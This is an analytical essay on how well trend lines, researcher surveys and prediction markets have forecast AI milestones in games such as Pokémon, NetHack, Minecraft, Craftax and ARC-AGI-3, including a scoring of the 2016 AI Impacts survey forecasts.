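| Compute | Predicted Elo in Craftax | Actual Elo |
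|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

An error of 81 points at the larger budget changes the expected win rate by about 11 percentage points. The average score was far less predictable. A similar line fitted to the average score did not match even the smaller budgets in Craftax, and its error at 10^18 was very large.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that Elo extrapolates reliably over a hundredfold increase in compute, but the last tenfold increase added only 98 points, less than half the gain expected from their trend line. Part of the shortfall may arise because they chose the best of several model sizes at 10^18 but tried only one at 10^19. Using the model size given by their law at each budget raises the gain to 123 points, which is still small enough to suggest that the curve was flattening.

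A rating also only compares agents with one another, so no rating means "finished the game". A forecaster could predict that next year's Craftax agent will beat this year's in three-quarters of instances and still not know whether it will complete anything. The average score tracks progress in the game more closely, but the researchers could not extrapolate it.

Progress in Craftax is irregular partly because agents sometimes drop one skill while learning another. On the first level, they learned to fight enemies for small rewards. They then found the entrance to the dungeon, which earned more, and largely stopped fighting. For a while a smaller model did better than a larger one, because it could reuse its capacity and got more practice for the same compute. A forecaster who tracked only victories over enemies would have seen a decline while the agents were getting further into the game.

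### NetHack in 2026

Language models have not made up the difference in NetHack. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models improve when they can learn from their own games. The models' parameters stayed fixed, but after every ten games each model reviewed those games and revised its stored notes, strategies and small programs for the next ones. Each model repeated this cycle 40 times. The table gives average scores at the start and end.

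| Model | First three rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 2,000 | About 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 1,500 | About 1,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 700 | About 730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 680 | About 800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 570 | About 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | About 210 | About 120 |

Opus 5.5 tripled its score but had made 90% of its fitted gain by round 11, so further rounds would probably add little. It is still far from winning the game, and its 6,000 points are below AutoAscend's 10,000, although the setups may differ too much for a close comparison.

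BALROG, a set of game tests for language models, measures how deep in the dungeon an agent got and how experienced its character became. According to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), it converts these into the probability that a human player at that point would go on to win, so the starting state counts as 0% and a win as 100%. This suits extrapolation better than points do because it gives winning a value, but the probabilities come from human games. Humans who reach a deep level have usually prepared for it, whereas an agent can run down the stairs and arrive with a character too weak to survive there. Its percentage would then exaggerate its chance of winning.

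Results also vary a lot between runs. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gave coding agents a searchable log of everything they had done. It found that the log helped in NetHack, but it warns of large differences between repeated games. With ten games per round, a forecaster could easily mistake a lucky round for the start of a trend.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a task consists of k subgoals, the agent achieves each with probability q, and a single failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing the task is

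P = q^k

MineRL's reward list has 12 items, from the first log to the diamond. With k = 12, the overall success rate stays close to zero until the agent is good at every subgoal:

| Success at each subgoal | Overall success | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 75% |
| 80% | 6.9% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 28% | Almost 100% |
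| 95% | 54% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 89% | Almost 100% |

If a task has 12 independent subgoals, and agents' success rate at each starts at 50% and rises ten percentage points a year, their success rate on the whole task is only 1.4% after two years but reaches 28% after four. Someone who tracks only whether agents complete the whole task would call that a breakthrough. The first success comes earlier than reliable success and just as abruptly, since the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from 2% to 75% in the first two years.

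A forecaster with data on the subgoals could see this coming by multiplying their success rates, whereas Laplace's rule would miss it.

Real subgoals are not equally hard. OpenAI's VPT agent found a diamond in only about a quarter of the episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe. Dreamer 4 made the pickaxe in 29% of episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%, so its equivalent figure is about 2.4%. Time limits account for some of these failures, but for both agents the last step was much harder than the average earlier step. Even if Dreamer 4 had made the pickaxe in every episode, its diamond rate would have risen only to about 2.4%.

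### When the agent can try again

In most Pokémon games, and in Minecraft when the player can return after dying, a failure costs time but does not end the attempt. The chain formula then no longer gives the chance of success. If each try at subgoal i takes τᵢ hours and succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected time to finish is

τ₁/p₁ + τ₂/p₂ + … + τₖ/pₖ

If a task has 12 subgoals and each try at a subgoal takes one hour, an agent that succeeds in 90% of tries at each needs about 13 hours on average. If one of the 12 succeeds only 1% of the time, the average rises to 112 hours. Improving the other 11 from 90% to 99% then saves about one hour, while improving the hard one from 1% to 2% saves 50 hours. If the hard one never succeeds, the agent never finishes, however good it is at the rest.

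With unlimited retries, agents therefore first complete a game only after they become able to pass the last obstacle that had blocked them entirely, as happened with the boulder switches of Victory Road. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, proposes reasoning from what a task requires instead of extrapolating from past capabilities, considering factors such as the available training data and the cost of getting reward signals. For a boulder puzzle, a forecaster could ask whether the model can see the switch and whether it gets any useful feedback before the puzzle is solved. The answers would help identify the obstacle but would not give a date.

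The chain formula remains useful for the forecaster's own uncertainty. Suppose a game has 12 obstacles, and the forecaster is 90% confident that agents will be able to pass each one by 2028. If the obstacles are independent, the probability that agents can pass all of them by then is 28%. Many obstacles call for the same skills, so the probability should be higher, but it can't exceed the lowest of the individual probabilities.

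### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known trend for long tasks. It tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four after adopting METR's new figures and adding newer models.

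A forecaster could try to date a Pokémon completion from this. A human playthrough of FireRed takes about 25 hours. From Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, released in November 2025, that is 2.2 doublings away:

| Doubling time | Date at which the horizon reaches 25 hours |
|---|---|
| 89 days | June 2026 |
| Four months | August 2026 |
| 196 days | February 2027 |

The first of these dates matches the Claude models well, since Opus 4.7 finished Red in May 2026, but the match was probably luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished Blue a year earlier, and GPT-5 finished Red in 2025 with a time horizon of under four hours. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon than GPT-5 but never got through Victory Road. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, too little to reverse the order of the two models.

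There are several reasons to expect such mismatches. The Pokémon agents used different harnesses. A first completion needs only one success in any number of tries, while the horizon is defined by 50% success. Human playing time is also a poor measure of how hard a game is for a model. Most of the 25 hours is spent walking and fighting battles that the agents could win, whereas the boulder puzzles that held up Opus 4.6 for months take a person minutes. If the horizon carried over directly to the game, those puzzles should have been among its easiest parts.

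Results in Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player fights up through a tower, suggest a similar gap. *Hurtling through 2026* checks a prediction about how AI agents would compare with a top human who has had 50 hours to learn the game. Agents won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one, though winning none of 21 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%. These results are well below what such a human would achieve, even though the agents had a harness built specially for the game, which the prediction did not allow.

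The trend is also becoming harder to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the games that agents have not finished take a human longer than that, so forecasts for those games would depend on time horizons that METR cannot currently measure reliably.

### Fast saturation in ARC-AGI-3

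AI scores on some games have risen from near zero to more than 60% within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the test, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (revised in April) reports a best AI score of 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports 30.16% on 24 July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on 3 September. The foundation treats the September score, which was achieved with the standard harness, as the like-for-like figure.

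At the release there was one very low score and no trend to extend. By late July a forecaster had two points, and the prediction for 3 September depended on the curve drawn through them:

| Curve | Prediction for 3 September |
|---|---|
| Straight line | About 40% |
| S-shaped (logistic) curve | About 66% |
| Exponential | About 120% |
| Actual result | 62.7% |

The exponential curve is impossible because the score can't exceed 100%. The logistic curve, which levels off near 100%, came close. But a curve with two parameters can always fit two points exactly, so the forecaster could not have checked its shape in July. The three results also come from different models by two developers, and the models' release dates determined when the points appeared.

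Agents do not improve this quickly in long games. Opus 5, which had reached 30% on ARC-AGI-3, gained only about 400 points in NetHack over 40 rounds of practice. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are short, while a NetHack attempt can end with one fatal mistake after thousands of good decisions, much as in the chain model.

As in Pokémon, the harness made a large difference. On the public games, the log from *PRO-LONG* raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 by 16 to 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. A forecast of when a model would pass 90% would therefore have been resolved that day only if results with the second harness counted.

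## Surveys of AI researchers about game milestones

A trend line includes only published measurements. AI researchers may also know which methods are close to working and which games nobody is trying to beat, so another way to forecast when AI will reach a milestone is to ask them. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has run four such surveys, all led by Katja Grace.

### Who answered

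For the first two surveys, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes the second survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) covers the fourth, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026.

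| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 |

The surveys' best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence, which means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The game questions are part of a longer list of questions about narrow tasks. Each respondent sees only four of these tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task in 2023.

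The organisers tried to avoid hearing only from people with strong opinions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they pay respondents about $50, send several reminders and describe the topic vaguely in the invitation. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page.

The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which is a more serious gap, at least for games. Portfolio reports that these companies have been publishing less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. These companies built the models that finished Pokémon and killed the Ender Dragon, so the survey probably misses many of the people who knew most about what such models could do.

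### The game items

AI Impacts asks respondents when each task will be feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to, and tells them to ignore whether any lab would. Respondents therefore don't have to predict who will fund an attempt or whether anyone will make one, both of which make a first completion hard to forecast. The drawback is that no one can tell whether a task was feasible if it was never attempted.

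The table shows the 2016 forecasts for tasks involving games. Respondents answered in years, so the dates shown are the median answers added to the survey date, August 2016. The last column shows which tasks AI systems had publicly achieved, as judged in February 2023 by Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.

| Task | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Achieved by February 2023? |
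|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | Yes |
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen" | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | No |
| Beat novices in half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | No |
| Beat the best Go players after limited training | 2020 | 2025 | 2036 | No |
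| Beat professionals at all Atari games | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | No |
| Win a randomly chosen computer game | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | No |
| Explain the machine's moves in any game it plays well | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Yes |

The 2023 respondents also thought AI would more likely than not be able to do each of these tasks within ten years. Grace and colleagues list six tasks with a combined forecast of more than ten years, and none of them is a game.

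None of the 2016 tasks mentions Minecraft or Pokémon. The closest is playing a randomly chosen computer game, whose 50% date passed in August 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar with unfamiliar games, but they are short and made for the test, whereas a randomly chosen computer game could be NetHack.

Levermore's ruling on the Atari task is debatable because Agent57 beat the human baseline in all 57 test games in 2020. If those games count as "all Atari games" and the baseline counts as professional play, the milestone was reached before the date by which the median respondent gave it even a 10% chance. If the task covers every game ever made for the console, Agent57's result doesn't show whether the milestone has been reached.

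### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent to one. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they give the chance that it will happen within set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

The two groups gave different answers, although both versions ask for three points on the same rising curve and should produce about the same dates. In 2016, the median respondent to the first version expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years, while the median answer to the second version was a 30% chance over the same period. In 2023, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first version and 34 years away in the second.

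The effect is less consistent for narrow tasks. Levermore compared ten such tasks at the ten-year mark in the 2016 data. Asking for a probability led to later forecasts for five tasks (including the randomly chosen computer game), the same forecasts for three (including an Atari task) and earlier ones for two.

Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. The dates in the table above come only from the fixed-probabilities version, so the 2026 date for a randomly chosen game would be later if it were based on answers to both versions.

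A seemingly minor change in a question's subject can shift forecasts even more. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task. In the December 2024 survey, the 50% date for all occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the date for all tasks.

### From three answers to one curve

To combine the answers, the researchers first fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a flexible family of curves for waiting times, with one parameter for shape (k) and one for scale (θ). When k = 3, the probability that the event has happened after t years is

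F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) · (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/θ

A respondent whose answers matched the 2016 medians for StarCraft would give a 10% chance of reaching the milestone within two years, 50% within five and 90% within ten. With θ = 1.87, the formula gives 9%, 50% and 90% for those times. It also gives probabilities for the years between, such as 56% within five and a half years.

The researchers then average everyone's curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year may be one that few respondents would have picked. Suppose half of them have the StarCraft curve just described and the other half expect everything to take four times as long. The average reaches 50% after about 9.3 years, when the first group puts the probability at 87% and the second at 13%.

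AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points on the probability curve instead of the median year. For full automation, it suggests reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### Levermore's scoring of the 2016 forecasts

Levermore scored the median forecasts for all 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey, using only the fixed-probabilities version of the questions. The earliest forecasts in the other version were for ten years ahead, so he could not yet judge them. He counted a task as achieved if someone had publicly done it by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to build the system, he used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

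Respondents had given dates for only three probabilities, so Levermore rounded down to the highest probability whose date had passed. For example, if a task had a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, he treated the forecast as 10% between those dates. If the 10% date had not yet arrived, he rounded up to 10%.

He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because many rulings were subjective. By his estimate the respondents had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21 on the halved scale, where always answering 50% scores 0.25. He also scored several altered versions of the forecasts:

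| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median answers as given | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| All dates 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| All dates 1.5 times later | 0.26 |
| All dates 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Same forecasts, shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |
| 10%, 50% or 90% picked at random | 0.36 |

Levermore concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate about both the overall pace and which areas would progress fastest. The evidence is better for the claim about overall pace. The score of 0.31 comes from a single random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Someone who expected nine successes but didn't know which tasks would succeed could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22. The experts' opinions about individual tasks therefore improved their score very little.

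Games were one of the areas where the respondents did worse. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they predicted in text and coding but more slowly in game playing and robotics. He marked all six game tasks other than poker and explaining moves as not achieved. His method gives these six a Brier score of 0.13, but much of that apparent accuracy comes from rounding. For example, respondents gave Angry Birds a 50% chance of being achieved within four years and a 90% chance within six, so their forecast for five and a half years was nearer 80% than the 50% he used. Drawing straight lines between the respondents' dates worsens the score for the six tasks to 0.22. It also implies that they expected two or three of the six to be achieved, whereas Levermore counted none.

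Some milestones may have gone unmet partly because no leading lab seriously tried to reach them. Angry Birds has simple controls and gives an immediate score for each shot, which should suit reinforcement learning, and it has an annual AI competition. Levermore thought it remained unbeaten mostly because no leading lab had made a serious attempt. He roughly guessed that if the top labs had spent the previous year on Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task, Go with limited training and folding laundry, they would have had a 40% to 50% chance of managing two of the four. If he is right, some of the forecasts he scored as too optimistic may have been correct about what was feasible.

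The result is also sensitive to how individual tasks are judged. Counting Agent57 as a success would double the Brier score for the six games from 0.13 to 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. It would raise the score for all 32 tasks from 0.21 to 0.24. Levermore accepted that high marks for a school essay could also count as achieved, since a chatbot that could plausibly earn them came out just after his cut-off. Making both changes would bring the score for all 32 tasks to 0.26. The respondents would have been too pessimistic about both tasks.

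### Did AlphaStar beat the best StarCraft players?

The most disputed ruling concerned AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Levermore first marked the task as achieved. He changed his ruling after a reader scoring the same forecasts objected that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions.

Much of the disagreement is about what "the best human players" means. AlphaStar had beaten professionals, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, notes that AlphaStar did not beat the very best players. It places AlphaStar in the top 0.15% on the European server, or roughly the top 1,000. Levermore added that AlphaStar won two out of three games against Serral, a leading professional, but that Serral played under heavy restrictions. He decided that the phrase should mean the very best players.

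The task also required the program to play from "a video of the screen". *Forecasting AI Progress* describes AlphaStar as using video input, but another reader said it didn't work from screen pixels. This reader still thought either ruling was reasonable. DeepMind had limited how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute, because winning through inhuman speed would not be interesting. The reader saw no reason why AlphaStar couldn't beat the champions without that limit and with an added network to interpret the screen. The task set no speed limit and required only that a lab *could* build such a system within a year.

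The choice makes a big difference to the date. If professionals count as the best players, AlphaStar reached the milestone by 2019, about two years before the median forecast. If a program has to beat the champions from screen images at human speed, AlphaStar did not reach it, and the date by which respondents gave a 90% chance of success passed in August 2026.

Whether StarCraft counts as achieved makes no difference to Levermore's Brier score, because his rounded forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 either way. When he revised his rulings on StarCraft and on explaining moves, the total rose from 0.19 to 0.21, entirely because of the ruling on explaining moves. Readers would have learned more about how well the experts forecast from an argument about Atari.

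### How much can averaging help?

The survey's organisers don't claim that individual respondents are good forecasters. AI Impacts points out that their answers differ so much that most must be far off. Grace and colleagues argue that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Levermore's count partly supports this. Across 32 tasks, the experts expected about nine successes and he found ten.

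How well this works depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the average of n answers has an error variance of

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 250 independent answers reduces the typical error to 6% of an individual's, but if the respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.2, it falls only to 45%, and inviting more people would hardly reduce it further.

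The framing effect is good evidence that AI researchers share errors. AI Impacts assigned people to the groups at random, so individual differences can't explain why one large group said 17 years and another said 34. At least one of the averages must be far wrong, and surveying more people would not show which. The same effect could easily shift the forecast date for a single game task by several years.

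Surveys are more useful for tracking how opinion changes, because AI Impacts keeps its wording almost identical. The 2019 survey changed many of the questions, so its answers can't simply be added to the series. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast moved earlier for 21 of 32 narrow tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. Since the surveys were 14 months apart, the expected wait had shrunk by about two years. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier over the same period, so respondents had apparently changed their minds much more about the distant future than about specific tasks.

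Respondents may also be slow to notice what AI can already do. The reader who had objected to the StarCraft ruling was much harsher about the 2022 survey, in which the median respondent expected AI to take about five years to achieve several tasks that ChatGPT achieved within months. The reader said that AI had achieved at least one of the tasks before the results came out. Levermore agreed that the respondents seemed poorly informed about recent developments outside their own areas. They had little reason to look anything up, since AI Impacts pays $50 regardless of how careful the answers are. Metaculus, by contrast, scores its forecasters and lets them revise their predictions whenever there is news.

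Survey answers can also be out of date by the time they are published. Respondents in December 2024 had not yet seen a language model finish a Pokémon game. AI Impacts published their answers in September 2026. By the end of that month, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all finished one, and developers had reported the first two Ender Dragon kills by language-model agents.

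## Crowd forecasts, prediction markets and personal predictions

Crowd forecasts should go out of date less than surveys do. The Pokémon runs were a test of this, because anyone could watch the agents live while predicting when they would finish.

### Two forecasts for Pokémon in 2025

Manifold is a prediction market that runs mainly on play money. Its users buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a share serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. A trader who thinks an event priced at 4% is 20% likely can expect to profit by buying, and buying pushes the price up.

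Manifold's *Before which date at midnight EDT in 2025 will any model conquer* (2025) offered a choice of 20 dates by which a model might finish Pokémon Red or Blue. On 19 April 2025 it had 16 traders. These are some of the prices:

| Date | Probability that a model finishes by then |
|---|---|
| 30 April | 3% |
| 8 May | 4% |
| 15 June | 7% |
| 15 July | 17% |
| 23 August | 19% |
| 8 September | 34% |
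| 15 September | 54% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue on 2 May. The market had given only a 4% chance to a finish by 8 May and did not pass 50% until mid-September, four and a half months after the actual finish. If Gemini's run counted, 18 of the 20 answers came true, 15 of them at prices below 20%. All 18 depended on that one run, so they amount to a single surprise.

The prices also rise unevenly, by two points between 15 July and 23 August and then by 20 in the week before 15 September, although there was no obvious reason to expect a finish that week. With 16 traders and 20 answers, one person's bet could probably set the price of an answer.

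Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) made the opposite mistake and predicted too early a date. On 3 July 2025, the five forecasters' median was 13 July, with quartiles of 12 June and 4 September, and they gave a 4.9% probability to dates after the end of the year. Claude finished in May 2026, ten months after the median.

Under the log score, the two mistakes are almost equally bad. Manifold's 4% scores ln(0.04) = −3.22, and Metaculus' 4.9% scores ln(0.049) = −3.02.

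The Metaculus forecast was also out of date. Its lower-quartile date had passed three weeks earlier, so at least a quarter of its probability was on dates that had already gone by without Claude finishing. If the probability between the lower quartile and the median was spread evenly, about 42% of the total was on past dates. Removing that share and rescaling the rest raises the probability of a finish after 2025 from 4.9% to about 8%, which is still far too low.

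Public evidence pointed to a much later date. Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), a market with 111 traders, recorded Claude's progress in detail. By about 9 June, Claude Opus 4 had at least three of the eight badges and had reached Celadon City, where the fourth gym is. It earned its third badge in fewer than 50,000 steps, compared with about 61,000 for Claude 3.7 in the second run. But to finish by 13 July, it would have had to complete the rest of the game in about five weeks, including Silph Co. and Victory Road, which no Claude model had yet attempted. The run ended in early August with the game unfinished. By then the Metaculus estimate, based on eight forecasters, had moved past 31 December.

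### Why one was late and the other early

The Manifold question covered any model and the Metaculus question only Claude, so at any given time, the probability of a finish by a certain date should have been at least as high on Manifold. Yet Manifold's traders gave a 17% chance that some model would finish before mid-July, and 11 weeks later Metaculus' forecasters gave Claude 50%. Claude's progress in those weeks can hardly explain the difference, which arose because the two small crowds disagreed about how hard the game was.

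The rules for outside help made the difference larger. Manifold let a developer change the model's settings and prompts during a run, so Joel Zhang could keep improving Gemini's harness until the agent finished the game. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* treats Claude's run as the best test of the underlying model, because Claude's harness gave it less help. A forecast of when any model would first finish therefore depended partly on how quickly a developer could fix problems, while a forecast for Claude depended mostly on how quickly Anthropic's models improved.

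Traders also seem to have paid too little attention to Gemini. If Gemini's first run was continuous, about 60% of its hours had already passed by 19 April. Traders seem to have made the same mistake in a second market, Manifold's *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* (an LLM is a large language model). Its description listed Claude 3.7 as the only model reported to have made significant progress. The market was at 44% on 1 March, with five traders, and at 38% on 10 March, with six. On 16 April, when Gemini was about halfway through its run, it was still at 41%, with ten traders.

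That market resolved Yes on 12 June, with 20 traders. A forecast of 41% gets a Brier score of 0.70, somewhat worse than the 0.5 for always answering 50%. One commenter had warned that the race might turn into a competition to write the best harness, which is roughly what happened. After Gemini's success, someone connected OpenAI's o3 to the Gemini harness, and o3 beat Red.

Doubts about the rules may explain part of the 4%. The creator of the Manifold market disqualified runs in which a human told the model to take a specific action, and expected Zhang to repeat a successful run without changes, which would have delayed the ruling. Such doubts can affect a price a lot. On 7 June, five weeks after Gemini finished Blue, Manifold's *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* was still at only 85%, with 84 traders. But the April forecast looks poor even under a strict reading of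 the rules. Gemini's second run started on 22 May and took 406.5 hours, so it ended around 8 June if it ran continuously. The market had put the chance of a finish by that date at 6%.

Metaculus asked the question about Claude again for 2026. One participant thought the community did very well this time, because from February on it mostly expected a finish in May or June. The same participant called the 2025 forecast a clear overestimate of Claude's speed and took some of the blame for regularly posting upbeat impressions of its progress. With only five to eight forecasters, one enthusiastic viewer can influence most of the group.

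The 2026 forecasters had an easier job because Opus 4.6 had reached Victory Road quickly, so they knew which obstacle remained, and new Claude models were coming out every few months. They still had to judge whether the next model would get through the cave, and their median of May or June was a good forecast. But this is one success, and the evidence for it is a participant's recollection.

### Forecast dates that keep moving

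Some forecast dates keep moving later as time passes. This can happen even to a good forecast, so it is not necessarily a sign of excessive optimism.

Suppose an event is equally likely to happen on any day, given that it has not happened yet, and the median wait is one year. After six months without the event, the median wait is still a year, so the median date has moved back by six months. The probability that the event happens by the original date has fallen from 50% to 29%. The forecaster could have foreseen this. At the start, there was a 29% chance that the event would happen within six months, which would have raised the probability to 100%, and a 71% chance that it would not:

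0.29 × 100% + 0.71 × 29% = 50%

In an unbiased forecast, the probability of an event can fall slightly many times and rise sharply only occasionally, because these changes balance out on average. Predicted dates that keep moving later are therefore evidence of bias only if, over many questions, too few events arrive early to offset the delays.

The median forecasts for two long-running Metaculus questions about games moved later. *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* is about a system that learns the Atari game in under half an hour. *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2 on its first run?* (2024) is about a puzzle game in which the player gets through a series of rooms by creating linked doorways in walls and floors.

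| Question | When read | Median | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 22 December 2024 | 27 July 2025 | 58 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 13 March 2025 | June 2025 | 59 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | After March 2025 | 29 April 2026 | 62 |
| Portal 2 | Early 2025 | 10 September 2028 | 17 |
| Portal 2 | 25 June 2025 | 10 September 2028 | 17 |
| Portal 2 | Autumn 2025 | 30 July 2029 | 18 |

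For Montezuma's Revenge, the passage of time explains some of the delay. July 2025 went by without a success, so anyone who had expected one by then had to choose a later date. But between December and March, the Metaculus median moved slightly earlier, even though nearly three months had passed without a success. In December 2024, the lower quartile was already in the past, at 4 August 2024. Some forecasters may have suspected that a system had already qualified without anyone noticing. It is more likely that many had made their forecasts years before, as the question opened in January 2021, and never returned to update them.

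For Portal 2, by contrast, hardly anyone expected a success in 2025. Even the lower quartile was November 2026, so a few months without a success provided almost no information. The median still moved more than ten months later between June and autumn, according to Metaculus, while the number of forecasters rose from 17 to 18. Some of the original 17 may have changed their minds, but one newcomer with a late date can shift the median of a group this small by months.

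Forecast dates for Angry Birds have also moved later, from 2020 in the 2016 survey of AI researchers to 31 January 2026 in Metaculus' autumn 2025 median.

### Standing forecasts for other games

VideoGameBench tests AI models on older video games. Metaculus' *What will be the highest average score among a selected subset* (2025) is a question about the best average score on a selection of these games at the start of 2028. The median forecast was 64.2% on 12 August 2025, with 30 forecasters, and 62.7% in September, with 94. In mid-October, with 100 forecasters, Metaculus showed 43.5%.

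The October quartiles were 22.7% and 78.1%. Someone who knew nothing about the test and considered every score from 0% to 100% equally likely would have quartiles of 25% and 75%, so the combined forecast of a hundred forecasters was slightly less certain than one made with no information. Such a wide spread may well have been reasonable for a forecast two years ahead, because ARC-AGI-3 scores later rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months, while NetHack scores hardly moved for most models.

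A much larger crowd has bet on general game-playing ability. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games* resolves Yes if an AI system can learn more than half of a wide range of games and play each at least as well as an amateur who is also new to it. Developers may spend days, but not months, connecting the system to a game. The system must also improve at a rate not too far below a human's, though ten times slower is acceptable.

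Manifold's *AI beats Minecraft (RSG) in under 10 minutes before 2028?* is limited to "random seed glitchless" speedruns, in which the player gets a randomly generated world and may not exploit bugs. The market allows harnesses but forbids slowing the game down or working out the world's layout from its code.

| Market | Earlier price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly selected games, in 2028 | 60% on 17 May 2025 (463 traders) | 47% on 19 April 2026 (551 traders) |
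| Minecraft in under 10 minutes, before 2028 | 30% on 13 September 2025 (93 traders) | 44% on 9 March 2026 (146 traders) |

The first Manifold market fell steadily, from 57% in December 2025, with 468 traders, to 51% in March 2026, with 539. The fall probably reflects a real change of opinion, because the question is about what AI will be able to do in 2028 and the absence of such a system in 2025 was no surprise. Meanwhile, Manifold traders became more confident about Minecraft. The two movements are compatible if developers are good at building an agent for one chosen game but have made less progress on agents that can take up any game. Both prices predate the autumn of 2026, when agents killed the Ender Dragon. GPT-6 Astra and Jev did it in under nine minutes, but in a world that their developer had picked in advance, which the RSG rules do not allow.

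A market on whether an AI agent would kill the dragon before 2026 stood at 9% on both 4 November and 19 December 2025. If the daily chance was constant, a 9% probability with 57 days left should have fallen to about 2% with 12 days left. Traders had little reason to correct the price, because a bet against an event at 9% earns at most about a tenth of the stake. As far as is known, no AI agent killed the dragon in 2025 (apart from the Reddit user's scripted bot, if it counts), so the forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.016. The first reported kill by a language-model agent came less than nine months after the deadline, but the score would have been the same if it had taken another 20 years.

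### The wider record on AI questions

There are too few forecasting questions about games to show whether forecasters are generally too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI. The largest relevant test is a tournament with prize money that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

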